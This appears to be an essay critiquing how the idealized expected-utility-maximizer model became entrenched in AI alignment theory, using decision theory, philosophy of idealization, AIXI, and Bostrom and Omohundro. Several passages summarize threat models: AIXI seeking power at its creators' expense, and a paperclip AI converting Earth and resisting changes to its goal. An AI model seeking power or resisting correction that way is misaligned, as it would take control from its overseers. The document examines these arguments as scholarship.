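# How idealized agent models become entrenched in alignment research

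## The utility-maximizing agent and what it leaves out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Much of its theory treats an advanced AI as an *expected-utility maximizer*. Such an agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how strongly the agent prefers it, and the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The model comes from the study of human choice. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, and it became a foundation of economics. When applied to a real person or machine, the model is usually an *idealization*, an assumption that its users know is false but adopt because it simplifies the reasoning.

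An idealization becomes *entrenched* when other work, tools and habits come to depend on it, which makes it hard to give up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the field in similar terms. It argues that the dominant practice takes expected-utility maximization as the standard for designing and analyzing AI, and has yet to absorb a good deal of published criticism. One possible explanation is that alignment researchers first used the utility maximizer as an aid to thought and later came to treat it as a premise. But some researchers argued from early on that sufficiently capable machines would come to resemble the model, so they were using it as a forecast rather than just an aid to thought.

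### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone is planning a long walk and thinks rain has a probability of 0.6. In this example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, carrying an umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome with utility 5. Without the umbrella the walker ends up either wet (utility 0) or dry and unencumbered (utility 10). The expected utility of an act $A$ is

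$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella scores $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$. Leaving it scores $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. A maximizer takes the umbrella.

If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured these gaps using preferences between gambles, as Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveler is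 indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and both scales represent the same preferences.

This only works if the agent's preferences among gambles hang together. Four axioms spell out what hanging together means:

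- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between a worse option A and a better option C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third option into both.

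Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in their *representation theorem* that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so $U$ and $aU + b$, with $a$ positive, represent the same preferences.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof starts from a pattern of preferences and derives numbers that summarize it. It doesn't assume that the agent stores these numbers or calculates expected utility. It also doesn't show that any actual agent has preferences of this kind, and it puts almost no limit on what the agent wants. A philanthropist can satisfy the axioms as easily as a miser. The proof takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given, but most real choices don't come with known probabilities. Leonard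 Savage's 1954 version removed that restriction by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. However, it required the agent to have preferences over some very strange acts, including one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Philosophers dispute most of the axioms. Must a rational agent be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty? Completeness requires it. Continuity implies that some sufficiently small risk of death is worth taking for 10 dollars, which many people reject, although the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill. The best-known trouble for independence is the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Draw one ticket from a hundred:

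| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 dollars | 2,500 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
| L2 | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars |
| L3 | 0 dollars | 2,500 dollars | 0 dollars |
| L4 | 2,400 dollars | 2,400 dollars | 0 dollars |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 pays for certain. They also prefer L3 to L4 because both are risky and L3 has the bigger prize. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires $0.34\,U(2400) > 0.33\,U(2500) + 0.01\,U(0)$ and the second requires the reverse inequality.

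### The money pump

Decision theorists' standard argument that violating the transitivity axiom is a mistake, and not just an unusual taste, is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and pays a trader 1 dollar to swap A for C, which it prefers. For the same reason, it pays another dollar to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now holds A again and is 3 dollars poorer. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean charges a new professor 20 dollars for each swap among three employment contracts, and the professor ends up back at the first contract, 60 dollars poorer.

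An agent that foresees the whole series of trades can escape this simple version by reasoning backwards. If it ever holds B, it will pay to get A, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A and less money. It would rather keep C, so it stops after the first trade, having paid 1 dollar for something it prefers to what it had.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the payment first. The agent holds A, and the trader offers to end the bargaining for a dollar. If the agent declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. It would accept the last swap because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it treats the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. It therefore treats the first offer as a choice between B and A minus a dollar, and it prefers the latter if the fee is small enough. Because it looks ahead, the agent pays to keep A, which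 it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson also defends money pumps for completeness and independence, and something close to one for continuity. These arguments are about which preferences are rational. *Coherence arguments* in AI add a forecast that capable machines will act as expected-utility maximizers, on the ground that machines that don't will end up worse off by their own standards.

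### States, rewards and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training systems by trial and error, has its own version of the ideal agent. The standard statement is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and running out of charge and needing rescue earns −3.

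The agent's objective is the expected value of the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones *discounted*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and its value can change which behavior is best. For example, an agent might choose between two repeating two-step loops, one that gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and another that gives 0 and then 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first loop is worth about 5.3 and the second about 9.5. Below $\gamma = 0.5$, the first is worth more. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. Every finite problem of this kind has at least one optimal policy.

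An agent following an optimal policy maximizes expected utility, where utility is the discounted sum of rewards. This class of utility functions is narrower than the one von Neumann and Morgenstern allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that because rewards attach to single steps, they cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise unless the state already records that someone made one. The word "reward" can also cause confusion, because the agent in the formal model seeks to maximize reward, whereas in practice a training algorithm uses it as a signal to adjust the policy. The trained system may or may not have reward as its goal.

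Sutton and Barto call optimality "an ideal that agents can only approximate". Solving for an optimal policy exactly requires accurate knowledge of how the environment works, enough computing power, and states that contain everything relevant about the past. They think these conditions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about $10^{20}$ positions, and they estimated that the fastest computers of the time would have needed thousands of years to finish the calculation.

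### What the model leaves out

The first omission is thus limited computation, and faster hardware does not remove the limit. Some utility functions are hard even to evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an agent that values a road network more if it allows a short enough round trip through every city. To know how much it values a given network, the agent would have to solve the traveling salesperson problem, and no known method for doing so stays fast as the number of cities grows.

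The model also takes the agent's goals as fixed. Gustafsson stipulates that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout each money pump. But people's preferences change with time and context, and a machine that can rewrite itself might change its own preferences.

Preferences can also have gaps. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom may find neither option better without finding them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

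An agent's parts may also have different goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent with a large goal, such as saving the world, that hands the subgoal of making money to a subsystem. If the subsystem has only that goal, it has reason to propose plans that look like ordinary money-making but would wreck the larger goal. The utility function of a unified agent does not represent this conflict.

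The omission that most concerns Demski and Garrabrant is that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Alexei can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and her own decision is part of what she has to reason about. Having to reason about her own decision breaks the formula for expected utility, at least on the common reading of $P_A(o)$ as an ordinary conditional probability. Suppose Emmy can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and knows herself well enough to be certain which she will take. The act she won't take then has probability zero, so computing the probability of an outcome given that act means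 dividing zero by zero.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses, so theoretical results that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply.

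Sutton and Barto also draw a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. They define the computation of reward as external to the agent, because the agent must not be able to change its task at will. But a physical machine gets its reward from hardware that it might be able to alter.

### A norm, a description and a claim about machinery

How much these omissions matter depends on what someone uses the model for. They might use it as a theory of how people ought to choose, which implies that the walker should take the umbrella. They might use it to describe behavior, claiming that the walker's choices fit the formula, whatever produces them. Most ambitiously, they might use it to describe internal machinery, claiming that something in the walker's head represents the values 5, 0 and 10, weighs them by probability and acts on the result.

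Evidence against one use of expected utility theory doesn't necessarily count against the others. The Allais choices are evidence against it as a description of how people choose, but someone who defends it as a norm can reply that those people are choosing badly. Economics mixes description and norm more than most sciences do. Hausman remarks in *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* that many of its generalizations about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose, whereas chemists make no claims about how molecules ought to behave.

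Inferring that an agent has utilities internally because its choices can be described as maximizing expected utility requires a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Reality Condition: if an agent *can* be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities, the agent really has them. Several philosophers reject it because the same agent can also be represented as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximize expected utility, and choices alone do not determine which representation is right. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as a mere representation of preferences. He argues that the first interpretation is better for descriptive work and that normative work requires the second.

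How demanding an axiom is depends on what "preferring" means. Completeness holds automatically if preferring means choosing, since an agent facing two options will end up with one of them, but it is a strong demand if preferring means judging one option to be better.

Without restrictions on the utility function, it is also too easy to describe behavior as utility maximization. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one hypothesis is that they like apples more. Another, in an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that they have a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second hypothesis fits perfectly but predicts nothing, and a similar function would fit a falling rock. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) argues more generally that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior once it applies to whole histories.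 Saying that an AI "maximizes some utility function" therefore rules nothing out unless one also specifies what the function is about, such as states of the world or the number of cans in a bin.

### The removal test

An assumption is *illustrative* if it makes an idea vivid or a problem tractable but the conclusion holds without it. It is *load-bearing* if the conclusion no longer follows once someone removes or weakens it. James Dewar uses the second term in his book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which describes a method for finding the assumptions on which an organization's plan depends. According to a Lateral Lens essay on the method, he and his colleagues had earlier called an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan. The research organization RAND's own summary of the book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), explains that such a method is needed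 because crucial assumptions become buried in people's thinking through familiarity.

The corresponding test for an argument is to weaken an assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows. The money pump, for example, concludes that an agent with cyclic preferences can end up paying for what it could have kept for free. The simple version assumes that the agent looks only one trade ahead. The upfront version reaches the same conclusion without that assumption, so the argument doesn't need a short-sighted agent. Both versions also assume that an agent with a strict preference will pay at least some small amount to act on it. Without this assumption, the agent can keep its cyclic preferences and lose no money, so the argument does depend on it. The argument also depends on the assumption that the agent decides at each point by considering only what still lies ahead, since an agent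 that could commit to refusing every offer would avoid paying too. This dependence shows which assumptions need defending but doesn't refute the argument, and Gustafsson recognizes it and defends both assumptions.

Sutton and Barto's claim that reinforcement learning can produce strong players does not depend on the optimal policy being attainable. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, plays with exceptional skill, even though it may choose badly in a large fraction of possible positions, most of which never come up in games against experts.

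The result of the test depends on what replaces the assumption. Replacing a perfect maximizer with an agent that acts at random is uninformative, because almost no conclusion about the maximizer would still follow. Better replacements stay close to the original, such as an agent that does well in the situations it trained on, or one whose preferences have a few gaps. Sometimes the conclusion still follows in a weaker form, with "might" in place of "will". If it no longer follows at all, only one argument for it has failed. The conclusion may still be true, and another argument may support it without the assumption.

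## When a false assumption is harmless and when it misleads

An argument can depend on a false assumption and still give a usable answer, if the assumption is close enough to the truth for the purpose. Physics students learn to calculate how long a ball takes to fall by ignoring the air. From a height $h$ the answer is $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, where $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 m/s². In reality air resistance grows roughly with the square of the ball's speed, until it balances the ball's weight and the ball stops accelerating. For a table-tennis ball this terminal speed, $v_T$, is about 9 m/s. With the air included, the time becomes

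$$t = \frac{v_T}{g}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(e^{gh/v_T^2}\right).$$

| Drop | Time, ignoring air | Time, with air | Landing speed, ignoring air | Landing speed, with air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.45 s | 0.46 s | 4.4 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 14.0 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
| 100 m | 4.5 s | 11.7 s | 44.3 m/s | 9.0 m/s |

The simple formula underestimates the time by about 2 percent at 1 meter, 17 percent at 10 meters and 62 percent at 100 meters. At 10 meters its estimate of the time might be good enough, but it overestimates the landing speed by 63 percent. So whether the assumption is acceptable depends on the height and on what one wants to know.

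Someone who knows the drag law can predict that the simple formula's error will stay small only while the drop is much shorter than $v_T^2/g$, which is about 8 meters here. Someone who had only dropped balls from a table would have found the formula excellent and would have had no sign from their measurements that it would fail for the 100-meter drop.

The false assumption "there is no air" can be restated as the true claim "over 1 meter, the air changes the fall time by about 2 percent." In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki recommends this kind of restatement, which turns a false assumption into the possibly true claim its user has in mind, so that the claim can be checked.

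### Putting the detail back

The most familiar defense of an idealization is that it is temporary. The modeler simplifies until the problem is manageable, then adds the missing detail back. The philosopher Ernan McMullin analyzed this practice in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). A model of a pendulum without friction predicts that it will swing forever, but real pendulums slow down, and a physicist can correct the model by adding a friction term. McMullin took the success of such corrections as evidence that the simple model had got something right. For the utility maximizer, the corresponding step would be to add limited computation or incomplete preferences and see whether the predictions improve.

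Many idealizations are not temporary. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes two kinds besides the Galilean. Minimalist idealization keeps only the causes that matter most, and nobody plans to restore the rest. The Ising model, for example, reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down and affect only their neighbors, yet it helps explain why real magnets lose their magnetism above a certain temperature. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models that contradict each other because each is better for some purposes, as weather forecasters do. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue that each kind has its own justification. A Galilean idealization can fairly be criticized if nobody has ever removed it, but this criticism doesn't apply to the Ising model, whose simplifications were meant to stay.

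Michael Strevens proposed in his book *Depth* (2008) that an idealization is safe if it distorts only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target", a standard that suits minimalist models. Under Boyle's law, halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. A common derivation assumes that the molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules collide billions of times a second, but in a thin gas the collisions don't affect the law. They do affect how fast a smell spreads across a room, so the same assumption would ruin an explanation of that. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes Strevens's position as the standard view and observes that its defenders typically justify idealizations one at a time. This is hard to do when a model needs several false assumptions together to produce any result, because removing one leaves no result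 to examine.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations are everywhere in science and that scientists make little effort to eliminate them. She thinks this is fine because idealizations help people with limited minds grasp particular patterns of cause and effect. For example, models of evolution often assume that a population is infinitely large, which removes the effects of chance and makes the effects of natural selection easier to see. But for a biologist studying forty birds on an island, chance may be the main subject, and the assumption would remove it. On this view, an idealization needs a purpose, and its success at one purpose doesn't justify using it for another.

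I think it would be a mistake to conclude that permanent idealizations need no checking.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers demand too much when they require modelers to check a model by reversing every simplification. Physicists have looser ways of connecting a model to more realistic ones, and these can still justify using it to draw conclusions about the world.

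### When the ideal case is a poor guide to the near-ideal one

A defender of the utility maximizer might argue that more capable machines will get closer and closer to being one, even if none ever is. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives a reason to be careful with this argument. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of a thing, and an idealization as a separate, possibly imaginary thing whose properties roughly match those of the real one. For example, "its speed is $gt$" is an approximation when it describes a ball's early fall through air. The idealization is a ball falling in a vacuum, which the description fits exactly.

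Turning an approximation into an idealization can fail. Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it describes very long capsules well. If he instead stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, the limiting shape is the same infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36, so the cylinder's ratio is wrong even for very long ellipsoids. Sometimes there is no limiting object. An infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its center, and no such points exist.

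Hutter's ideal agent AIXI similarly differs from its approximations, however close they are. It cannot consider an environment that contains a second AIXI, but it can consider one that contains a version simple enough to run on a real computer. An argument that capable machines approach the ideal agent, and that the ideal agent would do something dangerous, must therefore also show that the machines approach it in that particular behavior.

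### Three things that "assume" can mean

*'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) replies to the economist Milton Friedman, who had defended unrealistic assumptions in theories that predict well. Musgrave thought Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility assumption* is that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A *domain assumption* limits the cases to which a theory applies. A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification used in developing a better version of the theory.

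The same words can express all three. In an example of Musgrave's that Caamaño Alegre (2020) discusses in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, an economist writes "assume that the budget is balanced". This could mean that it makes no detectable difference whether the government's budget is balanced, that the results hold only if it is, or that the economist will deal with unbalanced budgets later. Each calls for different evidence, and so do the corresponding readings of an assumption about an AI:

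| Kind | "Ignore air resistance" | "The agent maximizes expected utility" | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The air makes no noticeable difference to this fall | The agent's departures from the model make no noticeable difference to the behavior in question | An estimate of the size of the difference |
| Domain | The result holds for falls in a vacuum | The result holds for agents that fit the model | Evidence that the agent in question fits it |
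| Heuristic | Leave out the air for now | Start with a perfect agent and add its limits later | A later version that includes the limits |

An assumption can legitimately change from one kind to another. Newton at first treated the planets' pull on one another as negligible. When astronomers' observations became more precise, he treated leaving it out as a first step, and his theory of perturbations later included it.

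Musgrave conjectured that under criticism a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption, and then into a merely heuristic one, and he worried that nobody would notice the change. For example, a researcher might claim that advanced AI systems will be so nearly rational that their lapses won't matter. A critic points to a capable system with large gaps in its preferences. The researcher answers that the argument was only ever about systems that maximize expected utility. This protects the argument from the counterexample, but the argument no longer implies anything about the systems people will build. When pressed on this, the researcher calls the assumption a useful starting point. Each retreat might be reasonable on its own, but the researcher would be wrong to keep asserting the original conclusion about advanced AI in general.

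Some people suspect that alignment research drifts in the opposite direction, with researchers becoming so used to a heuristic assumption that they begin to treat it as a negligibility assumption, even though no one has estimated how much it leaves out. In either direction, the conclusion ends up stronger than the evidence for the assumption supports.

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, replaces the heuristic kind with *tractability assumptions*, which people make because they can't otherwise solve the problem, or can't solve it efficiently. His main example is the economist Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth. It takes the growth of output and subtracts the growth of labor and capital, weighted by their shares of costs. Calculating those shares requires marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and nobody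 had data on it. Under perfect competition marginal cost equals price, which is easy to observe, so Solow assumed perfect competition.

Solow's method showed US productivity rising in booms and falling in recessions. Robert Hall later dropped the method's assumption of perfect competition and attributed at least part of this pattern to the gap between firms' prices and their marginal costs. Werner Roeger found that the same gap explained more than 90 percent of the difference between two versions of Solow's measure that should have matched in theory. Solow had openly acknowledged the assumption as a drawback of his method, but the distortion it caused became clear only after other economists found out how to do without it.

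### Agreement among models

Modelers who cannot remove a false assumption often replace it with a different false one and check whether the result still holds. Philosophers call this *robustness analysis*. Richard Levins defended it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A standard example is the Volterra principle: a poison that kills both predators and prey increases prey's share of the survivors. The mathematician Vito Volterra first derived it from equations for whole populations. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later found the same effect in simulations of individual animals, so the principle does not depend on simplifications specific to the equations.

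A result that fails to hold in other models can be as informative as one that does. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes Kevin Zollman's finding, from models of scientific communities, that scientists who share less information can be better at settling on the right theory. Several other models gave the same result, but one that represented scientists as exchanging arguments did not. Comparing the models helped researchers identify which assumptions were responsible.

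William Wimsatt, another early defender of the method, warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly believe that their models are independent. In "False Models as Means to Truer Theories" (1987), he also argued that a model known to be wrong can serve as a baseline, a use that requires no agreement between models. The Hardy–Weinberg theorem in genetics describes a population without natural selection or chance fluctuations. No natural population is like that, but a biologist can compare a real one with it to see the effects of those forces. A perfectly rational agent could serve the same purpose for someone studying how AI systems depart from rationality, even if no system resembles it.

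The main objection to robustness analysis is that the models in a set always share something. *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) pointed out that a robust result may reflect what the models have in common and nothing about the world. *Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, 2011) concluded that robustness analysis can discover hypotheses but not confirm them. One of its examples is Henry Horn's model of how forests change, which assumed that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. Horn showed that the result survived without this assumption, but the model had other false assumptions that he did not test. *Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh, 2013) posed a dilemma about the assumption a modeler substitutes for a false one. If the substitute is true, the modeler could have used it from the start and had no need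 of robustness analysis. If it is also false, the worry about false assumptions remains.

There are decent replies to this criticism. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, point out that a set of false assumptions can sometimes cover all the possibilities between them, in which case it doesn't matter which one is closest to the truth. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer*, argue that no model is free of false assumptions, so demanding that modelers clear every one would rule out all models. They think a result deserves more confidence when it doesn't depend on a dubious assumption, provided that the core assumptions are reasonably realistic. But they agree with the critics that robustness analysis won't help if everyone in a field relies on an assumption without questioning it. If ten arguments reach the same conclusion from ten different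 utility functions, that is evidence that the choice of utility function doesn't matter, but not evidence about agents without a utility function.

### A valid proof and an uncertain world

In "The Vanity of Rigour in Economics" (2007), Nancy Cartwright questions whether results deduced in an economic model hold outside it. A physicist who has learned how gravity acts in a vacuum can use that knowledge in air, because gravity still pulls in the same way and drag is one more force to add. Economists have few such general principles, so to derive anything they have to add many detailed assumptions about an imaginary economy, and the result may depend on those details. One of Cartwright's examples is a model by Christopher Pissarides in which unemployment persists because people lose skills while out of work. Loss of skill might well have that effect in real economies, but the proof establishes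 it only for the workers in the model.

Making the proof more rigorous does not close this gap, and may widen it if the extra precision requires more special assumptions. In an example that Caamaño Alegre repeats, Tony Lawson deduces that all polar bears are white from the premises that all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white. The deduction is valid and the conclusion is more or less true, but the deduction gives no reason to believe it. Likewise, checking a theorem about expected-utility maximizers can establish that it follows from its premises, but finding out whether a particular AI system satisfies those premises requires examining the system.

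### Questions to ask of an idealized-agent argument

- Which property of the ideal agent does the conclusion actually use, and would a weaker version of that property be enough?
- Does the argument treat the assumption as negligibly false, as a limit on its scope, as a first step or as a convenience? Does the conclusion stay within what that allows?
- How large is the error for the specific behavior at issue, and under what conditions does it grow?
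- Has anyone put the missing detail back in, and what happened to the conclusion?
- If real systems are supposed to approach the ideal agent, do they approach it in the behavior that matters?
- If several arguments agree, which assumptions do they all share?
- What evidence, apart from the proof itself, suggests that the argument applies to the AI system in question?

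## How the model entered alignment research

AI researchers borrowed the rational agent from economics as a description of what they wanted to build. The field's standard textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) reports that the textbook defines AI as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and act on them. That definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, but the textbook also takes from economics the standard that a good agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome. Russell and Norvig concede that perfect rationality takes too much computation in complicated environments, but they adopt it as a starting point for analysis, which makes it a heuristic assumption in Musgrave's terms. Russell also argued for a different target,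 *bounded optimality*, meaning the best program for a machine with given limits.

The computer scientist Michael Wellman saw the same borrowing more widely in AI. His *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* listed the usefulness of a "rationality abstraction" among the premises that AI researchers were increasingly adopting, explicitly or not. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that the field aims to construct "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, which they called mythical. Treating this agent as an engineering goal, they asked how to design rules for an economy of AIs if researchers succeed or come close enough for it to be useful to think of AIs as rational.

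The vocabulary spread to systems that nobody had designed as rational agents. Naudé describes training an image classifier to make fewer errors as equivalent to maximizing the training algorithm's utility. The equivalence is mathematically valid, but the algorithm does the maximizing, which gives no reason to think the finished classifier has preferences. Naudé himself concludes that expected utility theory limits AI to narrow applications.

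### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is the rational agent with nothing left vague. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which includes a reward $r_t$. If its life ends at step $m$, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

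1. Take every computer program $q$ that, when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions, outputs the percepts in question. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out.
2. Give each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit, the shorter one counts eight times as much.
3. Add up the rewards in each possible future and weight them accordingly.
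4. Find the best plan, including the best response to everything that might happen, and take its first action. Then observe the result and start again.

The first step involves infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can identify all the ones that never finish. AIXI is separate from its world because, in the formula, only actions and percepts pass between the two.

Alignment researchers valued AIXI anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered it a turning point because it was the first complete specification of such an agent, and because it let people say precisely how a capable agent could fail to share human values. AIXI maximizes its reward signal, regardless of what the people sending it intended. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power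 at its creators' expense no matter what form of reward they chose. They extend AIXI to other utility functions, partly because letting users specify the utility function may be useful for alignment.

Wyeth and Hutter's extension shows why a full specification is useful. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a while, and it is unclear whether the agent should treat this as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, the first action always gives a reward of 1, while the second gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending everything before the agent receives it. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. The agent therefore avoids the risk without having survival as a goal. If every reward were negative, though, an agent that counts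 termination as zero would do best to die. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's failure to predict further percepts corresponds to a real chance of death. They also point out that AIXI's reward target reflected the promise of reinforcement learning, whereas developers now train frontier systems primarily to predict the next token of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

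### Bostrom's paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He first used the example to support the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He later returned to it to describe a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in designing the goal system, after which the AI turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom called the whole discussion a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

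The paperclips are clearly illustrative, and staples would do as well. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a wiki article, says the goal was chosen because nobody is likely to implement it and because it carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer. The example's first use, showing that an AI could have inhuman motives, doesn't require maximizing, since an AI that wanted exactly a thousand paperclips would also have such motives. But without maximizing, it is much less clear why the AI would need the whole planet.

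In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X won't turn itself into one that wants Y if doing so would make X less likely. He doesn't appeal to expected utility theory anywhere in the paper. He adds that the argument may not hold for humans, who might not have a top goal. It holds for a superintelligence that has "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and he recommends building one that way so that a friendly AI would stay friendly. The single-goal agent is therefore partly a safety proposal here. The same stability becomes dangerous when the goal is wrong, and Bostrom says that the paperclip AI would resist any attempt to change its goal.

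### Omohundro's forecast

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who founded the company Self-Aware Systems, made the much stronger claim that self-improvement causes systems to converge to an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. The claim appears in the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He developed it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and summarized the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript he approved.

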